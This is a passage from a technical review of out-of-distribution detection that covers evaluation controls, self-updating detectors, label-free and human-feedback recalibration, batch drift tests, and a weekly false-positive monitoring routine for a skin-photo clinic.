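The method gives stable comparisons with modest computation. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues first compared eight detectors over 100 random splits, then ran their cross-validation ten times. Differences in detection rate that were significant over the 100 splits reappeared, on average, in more than nine of the ten runs.

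However, the training and test classes can still come from the same OOD dataset. The results of the 100 splits, which also kept the test classes out of training, suggest how much this affects detection rates. The table averages the eight detectors' published detection rates at a 5% FPR, before and after the network was trained on other classes from the same OOD source.

| ID data | OOD data | No outlier training | After outlier training |
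|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 42.1% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 26.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.8% | 22.4% |
| Some CIFAR-100 classes | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 27.9% | 30.3% |

Outlier training made detection nearly perfect on Textures and TinyImageNet. It hardly helped when the ID and OOD classes both came from CIFAR-100, where the detector had no difference between datasets to learn. Before outlier training, the detectors did slightly better on the CIFAR-100 split than on TinyImageNet, which suggests that the split isn't just a harder task. Most likely, the network learned to recognise the other datasets, but confirming this would require a test on a third dataset.

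Cross-validation over classes can reduce chance variation, but an evaluator should also leave out whole datasets. Taking some ID and OOD classes from one collection is also a useful test.

### Boxes with no object

Lee, Park and Kang devised a negative control for detectors that judge individual objects. For each box around an object, they place another box of the same size in the same image, where it overlaps no detected object. If a score responds only to objects, these background boxes should get similar scores in ID and OOD images, and the AUROC between them should be 50%. An AUROC above or below 50% means that the score separates the two sets of images by something other than the objects.

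They applied the check to SAFE, a small network that detects OOD objects from an object detector's internal features. With BDD100K driving scenes as ID data and the OpenImages photo collection as OOD data, SAFE had an AUROC of 95.3% on real objects. On background boxes, its AUROC was 43.5 points from 50%, compared with only 5.1 points for maximum softmax probability on the same images.

A second check changes the dataset but keeps the object classes the same. Lee, Park and Kang replaced the ID objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO, which also supplied the OOD images. SAFE's AUROC, which was 78.6% in the ordinary test, fell by 28.4 points, leaving it close to chance.

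Their own score, the Mahalanobis distance with separate rankings for each group of boxes, did better but didn't pass every check. Its AUROC on background boxes was within 6 points of 50% in three of the four pairings of ID and OOD data, but it was 73.5% in the fourth, PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages. The 94.5% AUROC they report for real objects in that pairing may therefore depend partly on the rest of the image.

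A score that fails the check may still be useful. As with boxes that touch the edge of the image, the surroundings are worth using if they also accompany unknown objects in deployment. Passing isn't conclusive either, since a score could respond to sharpness or colour inside objects but not in plain background.

A detector that judges whole photographs has no background boxes to test, but the second check still works. The clinic could run its detector on ordinary moles from the archive that supplied the burns. If the detector flags those moles as often as it flags the burns, its detection rate on the burns is not evidence that it recognises burns. The clinic could also photograph some burns with its own cameras.

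### Detection rates for named sources

No collection of OOD datasets can represent every input that the training data lacks. Shafaei and colleagues point out that a detector fitted on any set of outliers, however large, can still encounter a kind that isn't in the set. Testing has the same problem, because evaluators can add more datasets but have no list of all possible datasets from which to draw a random sample.

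If a detector flags 950 of 1,000 texture photographs, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 93.5% to 96.3%, but only for that source of textures. More texture photographs would narrow the interval, but the evaluator still wouldn't know how often the detector flags other out-of-distribution inputs, such as photographs of burns. The false-positive rate doesn't have this limitation, because the evaluator has defined which inputs count as in-distribution and can sample them.

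The evaluator should report a separate detection rate for each OOD source, all at the same threshold, and name the sources used for fitting or tuning. Pooling the images can hide large differences between sources. In the ImageNet suite that Lee and Kang used, SSB-hard supplies 55.6% of the OOD images, so a pooled detection rate would mostly reflect that dataset. Weighting the five datasets equally avoids this, but the average still depends on which datasets the benchmark's designers chose.

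Some developers know which OOD inputs to expect. A hospital that is about to receive scans from a new machine can collect a sample and estimate the detection rate for that machine as reliably as it estimates the FPR. That estimate doesn't apply to the next machine the hospital buys.

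## Keeping the false-positive rate under control after deployment

A detector with a measured FPR of 5% before release may have a much higher one six months later, even if the clinic's patients still have ordinary moles. A new lamp or a camera update can raise the scores of ID photographs while the threshold stays the same. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that raises alerts when audio recordings differ from a deepfake detector's training data. Drift in genuine recordings caused some of the alerts.

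The clinic can keep the threshold fixed and let it become outdated, or update the detector using recent inputs. Those inputs are unlabelled, however, and any OOD ones among them would raise the threshold. In Balachandran's tests, outdated thresholds gave nearly twice the intended FPR, but many detectors that updated themselves became worse than if they had never changed.

### Detectors that learn from their own flags

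To adapt to the OOD inputs that actually arrive, some detectors store inputs they have judged OOD and give a higher OOD score to any new input that resembles them. In the design Balachandran tested, the detector stores a fixed fraction of every batch, choosing the inputs that look most OOD, even if the batch contains only ID inputs.

Suppose only 1% of inputs are OOD, but the detector stores 10% of all inputs. Then at least 90% of the stored inputs are ID. Storing them raises the scores of similar ID inputs, so the detector becomes more likely to store those too.

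Balachandran calls the share of the store that is really ID its impurity, ρ. The expected share of new additions that are ID closely follows a straight line:

q(ρ) = a + bρ

Here *a* is the share of wrong additions when the store is clean, and *b* measures how strongly old mistakes lead to new ones. The impurity settles at ρ = a/(1 − b), where new additions are as impure as the store. When 1% of inputs were OOD, *a* was 0.94 and *b* was 0.03, giving an impurity of 97%. When half were OOD, *a* was 0.02 and *b* was 0.90, giving 20%. The store is therefore most impure when OOD inputs are rare, as they usually are in deployment.

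The tests covered 96 settings with image, text and document data. When OOD inputs made up at most 10% of the data and arrived in bursts, updating the detector lowered its AUROC by an average of 16.3 percentage points. In a repeat with new random seeds, the average drop was 11.4 points. When OOD inputs made up 1% of the data and arrived in bursts, updating lowered the AUROC in all 96 settings.

Storing less reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. In a smaller test, the average loss was 8 points when the detector stored 5% of each batch and 37 points when it stored half. The failing detector often flagged almost nothing, so its FPR fell towards zero. A team that watched only for extra false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

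### A gate based on frozen evidence

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares each input with a fixed reserve of known ID inputs to determine what to store. This comparison doesn't use the store, so earlier mistakes can't cause new ones. Each candidate gets a conformal p-value against the reserve. With the published settings, it can enter the store only if that p-value is about 0.6% or lower, and few ID inputs get p-values that low. For batches of 64 inputs and a reserve of 1,500, the theoretical limit is an average of about 0.6 wrong additions per batch.

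In the main tests, the store's impurity never exceeded 11.1%, and the FPR averaged 5.6% against a target of 10%. Balachandran also simulated an attacker who makes OOD inputs resemble those in the reserve. The store stayed clean and the FPR didn't rise, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

The gate prevents the damage, but on these data a developer would do better without the store it protects. WARDEN splits its false-positive allowance between the original score and an input's similarity to the store. Its detection rate was typically 11 points lower than when the original score got the whole allowance.

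The guarantee also requires the reserve to match the current ID data. Balachandran took the reserve from the same ID test data as the stream, but a clinic whose photographs have drifted would have to collect and label a new reserve.

### Recalibrating without labels

The threshold of a detector without a store can also go stale. Balachandran offers a second procedure, CDC, that resets the threshold using the scores of recent unlabelled inputs. Suppose 10,000 recent inputs include 500 OOD ones, so the OOD share π is 5%, and the target FPR α is 10%. An FPR of 10% on the 9,500 ID inputs means 950 false positives. If the detector flags only the 950 highest-scoring inputs, its FPR can't exceed 10%, even if every flagged input is ID. In general, CDC sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring fraction α(1 − π) of the inputs.

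This is stricter than necessary when the detector works well. If all 500 OOD inputs are among the 950 flagged inputs, only 450 ID inputs are flagged, and the FPR is 4.7%. A lower threshold could have caught harder-to-detect OOD inputs while keeping the FPR within the allowed limit.

CDC also has to estimate π, the fraction of recent inputs that are OOD. It computes a p-value for each recent input against the old ID reserve. If all the inputs were ID and nothing had drifted, about half of the p-values would exceed 0.5, so CDC attributes any shortfall to OOD inputs. If only 4,500 of 10,000 p-values exceed 0.5, the estimate is 1 − 4,500/5,000, or 10%.

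Upward drift in the ID scores also lowers that count. CDC then overestimates π and sets a stricter threshold, which keeps the FPR low. OOD inputs that look typical are dangerous because they make CDC underestimate π. A developer worried about this can fix a maximum OOD share in advance, but the detector then catches somewhat fewer OOD inputs.

Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where drift had pushed the old threshold's FPR to at least 12%. With a 10% target, CDC's FPR averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. Its median detection rate was 67% of the rate achieved by a threshold set on labelled, up-to-date ID data. That figure fell from 81% when 1% of inputs were OOD to 54% when 10% were.

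### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Part of this loss is unavoidable, and Balachandran proves it by constructing two situations that look identical without labels. Suppose a threshold originally had an FPR of exactly 10%, and 145 of the latest 1,000 inputs score above it. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Outliers have arrived.** There are 950 ID inputs, of which 95 score above the threshold, as intended. The other 50 inputs are OOD. They all score above the threshold, and their scores are distributed just like those of the 95.
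- **The ID data have drifted.** All 1,000 inputs are ID, and 145 of them now score above the threshold.

The scores are the same in both cases, so any rule that works without labels must choose the same new threshold for both. If the ID data have drifted, the rule can flag at most 100 of the 145 inputs without exceeding a 10% FPR, so it must raise the threshold until the other 45 fall below it.

If outliers have arrived instead, the higher threshold stops flagging the same proportion of outliers as of high-scoring ID inputs, because their scores are distributed in the same way. It catches 100/145 of the outliers, or 69%. Someone with labels would have kept the old threshold and caught all 50 outliers, with an FPR of 10%.

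The same reasoning works for any α and π. The share of the stream above the old threshold is π + α(1 − π), and the rule may flag only a share α. It follows that

detection rate ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π))

With a 10% target, the limit is 92% if 1% of inputs are outliers of this kind and 53% if 10% are. Stricter targets lower the limit sharply, to 17% with a 1% target and 5% outliers.

The limit applies to outliers that score like the top of the ID distribution, so a label-free rule can do better if the OOD inputs score far above everything else. CDC's median of 67% is close to the 69% limit, but this doesn't show that CDC was nearly optimal on the tested data. Balachandran acknowledges that the tested outliers were easier than the theoretical ones and that part of the loss came from CDC's safety margins.

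A developer who wants to hold the FPR and still catch such outliers therefore needs either a further assumption or some trusted labels. The developer could assume that OOD inputs score well above any drifted ID input, but unlabelled data can't confirm this. A handful of labels may be enough to choose between the two explanations above. If outliers have arrived, 50 of the 145 high-scoring inputs are OOD, so a reviewer who checks ten of the 145 at random has about a 1% chance of finding no OOD inputs.

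### Human labels that control the other error

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses expert labels to adjust the threshold continuously. An expert labels every flagged input and a small random share *p* of the accepted ones. Each OOD input found in that sample counts 1/*p* times, to represent those that nobody checked. If *p* is 2%, each one stands for about 50. The detector starts by flagging everything, and the threshold rises only as far as an upper confidence bound on the miss rate allows.

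Vishwakarma and colleagues call a missed OOD input a false positive, so the guarantee limits misses, despite the paper's title. They note that the best threshold for their purpose doesn't depend on the ID distribution. If ID scores drift upwards, the threshold therefore doesn't change, and the expert receives more and more ID inputs.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the score on the OOD inputs that experts find, which lets the detector accept more ID inputs at the same miss rate. The guarantee again covers misses, and it holds only while the OOD inputs keep coming from the same source. When the source changed, the miss rate could exceed its limit until the detector adapted.

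### Testing a whole batch

Labelling takes time, so a team may first want an automatic check on whether recent inputs, taken together, still resemble the calibration data. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, do this with the confidence scores of an ordinary classifier. The test has three steps:

1. Record the classifier's confidence on a large set of ID images.
2. Replace the confidence of each new image with the share of recorded confidences below it. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
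3. For each value between 0 and 1, compare it with the fraction of the batch that lies below it. Flag the batch if the largest gap exceeds a limit.

For a batch of *m* images and a target false-alarm rate α, the limit is approximately √(ln(2/α) / 2m). When α is 1%, the limit is 16 percentage points for 100 images and 5.1 for 1,000. A larger batch can therefore reveal a smaller change without raising the false-alarm rate.

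Sun and Lampert checked this on random batches of ImageNet test images, using five networks and target false-positive rates from 0.01% to 50%. The measured rates stayed close to the targets. A test based on how often the network predicted each label raised far too many false alarms, because most of the 1,000 labels appeared too rarely in a batch.

Testing in batches also made some difficult shifts detectable. For animals outside ImageNet's classes, confidence scores overlapped so much with those for ordinary images that no test of a single score could have a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its FPR. With batches of 1,000 and a 1% target FPR, KS(conf) detected essentially every batch of these animals. Checking for low average confidence missed every batch of bobcats because the networks were more confident about bobcats than about ordinary images.

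A batch test is poor at finding isolated OOD inputs. If ten images in a batch of 1,000 are OOD, they can change the gap by at most one percentage point, far less than the limit of 5.1 points. If the batches are very large, the test flags differences too small to matter. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not.

### When a flagged batch is a false alarm

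A batch test produces a false positive when it flags a whole batch of ID data. A batch can be abnormal, however, even if each input in it is ID. Suppose a camera freezes and sends the same ordinary photograph 1,000 times. Each copy is an ID image, so a detector that judges single images would be wrong to flag it. Flagging the batch is still correct, because a working camera would never produce it. KS(conf) detected such failures with batches as small as 30.

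False-positive rates per batch and per input aren't comparable, so they can't go in the same column of a table. Among a million ID inputs, a 1% FPR per input means 10,000 false flags, while a 1% FPR per batch of 1,000 means about ten false alarms. Those ten alarms might require ten quick checks of a camera, or 10,000 reviews if someone must review every input in a flagged batch. Converting one kind of detector into the other also changes the rate. If a team set a threshold for a 1% FPR per input and flagged a batch whenever any of its 1,000 inputs crossed it, almost every batch would be flagged.

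*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses yet another definition. It studies tabular foundation models, which make predictions about a new table from labelled examples supplied as input, without retraining. Its test, CALD, takes 128 unlabelled rows and briefly trains the model's last layers so that its predictions on those rows differ from its earlier ones, while its predictions on a small set of labelled in-distribution rows stay correct.

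These goals conflict if the new rows resemble the labelled ones, so the error on the labelled rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can change its original predictions on them and still fit the labelled rows, so the error falls. CALD repeats the procedure on *K* known ID batches and flags a new batch if its error is lower than almost all of theirs. The probability of flagging an ID batch is at most α + 1/(*K* + 1), or about 7% with 50 reference batches and a 5% target.

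In their main comparison, however, Nguyen and colleagues count an alarm as false if the data have shifted but the model's accuracy has dropped by less than about 4.8 percentage points. The 7% bound doesn't apply to such batches. On hospital readmission data for people with diabetes, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after the shift, yet both versions of CALD flagged at least 92% of batches. An evaluator looking for any change in distribution would count these alarms as correct. The bound also doesn't cover the main published results for unshifted batches, because the researchers used known OOD data to choose a training setting. They report similar average detection with a fixed setting.

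*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) likewise argues that monitors should ignore shifts that don't hurt performance. That makes sense for monitoring a classifier, but a change of lighting could double the OOD detector's FPR without affecting the classifier's accuracy. The clinic would miss this if it monitored only accuracy.

### Testing again and again

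Even a correct test produces false alarms if a team runs it often enough. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who tests every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. The expected number is about 18.

Some popular tests do much worse. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. The population stability index, which compares the shares of data falling into ten ranges, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. Its usual threshold doesn't depend on batch size, so small batches exceed it by chance.

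Farran's alternative is to keep a running total of evidence that, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1. If the team raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, over the detector's whole life. This can slow detection, as Farran found when drift affected only part of the input space.

The same idea works for error rates estimated from labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels predicted by a model, and uses the human labels to correct the model's bias. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance chosen in advance. Because the average covers the whole deployment, the alarm is slow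 to respond after a long period of low error. If the error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then 15% for ten, the average is still only 6.7%, so a team should also track the error rate over a recent window.

### A monitoring routine

The clinic can measure its current FPR directly by labelling a random sample of the photographs it receives. Each week it could do the following:

1. Draw photographs at random from everything that arrived, both flagged and accepted, until 400 of them are ID.
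2. Have a reviewer decide which are ID, using the written declaration and without seeing the scores or flags.
3. Count how many of the 400 ID photographs the detector flagged, and record the FPR with its interval.
4. Recalibrate if the count reaches a limit set before release.

With a 5% FPR, the detector flags about 20 of the 400 in-distribution inputs each week, and a count of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 7.6% for the FPR. The clinic shouldn't recalibrate whenever the weekly FPR exceeds 5%, since that would happen by chance in almost half of all weeks. If the limit is 36 flags a week, a detector with a true FPR of 5% has about a 3% chance of reaching it at least once in a year. If the FPR jumps to 10%, the clinic has about a 77% chance of noticing in the first week and 95% within two.

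This limit often misses small changes. At an FPR of 7%, the count reaches 36 in only about one week in 13, so the clinic should also pool several weeks of results and set a separate limit for the total. It should base both limits on the highest FPR it can tolerate and on the rate measured before release. If the true FPR at release was already 6%, the count has a 43% chance of reaching 36 at least once within a year, even without drift.

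Many organisations already review every flagged input, which makes monitoring much cheaper. Suppose a hospital group receives 10,000 photographs in a week, the detector flags 600, and reviewers find that 560 of those are ID. The group also labels a random 2% of the 9,400 accepted photographs, and 187 of these 188 are ID. Each one represents 50, so there are about 9,350 accepted ID photographs, and the FPR is

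560 / (560 + 9,350) = 5.7%

The interval is roughly 5.2% to 6.1%, which is much narrower than a sample of 400 would give and required only 188 extra labels. The one OOD photograph among the accepted ones suggests that the detector missed about 50 that week, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case.

The clinic should recalibrate after some changes without waiting for an alarm. For example, if it buys a new camera, it should label photographs from that camera and check the FPR on them before relying on the old threshold. It should also keep separate weekly counts for each camera.

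After an alarm, the clinic should first inspect the flagged in-distribution photographs, because the cause may be something it can fix without changing the threshold, such as a dirty lens. If the photographs have changed in a way that is harmless and likely to last, the clinic collects newly labelled in-distribution photographs, sets a new threshold on some and measures the false-positive rate on the rest. It should not use the sample that triggered the alarm for either step, because that sample may have contained unusually many high scores by chance.

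The clinic should then test the detector on saved OOD images, altered to reflect any lasting change in its equipment. A higher threshold can restore the FPR but leave the detector catching few OOD images, as Shahriyar and colleagues found with compressed X-rays. If the detection rate has fallen too far, the clinic needs a new score or a retrained model. Until it has one, people should review the photographs the detector accepts.
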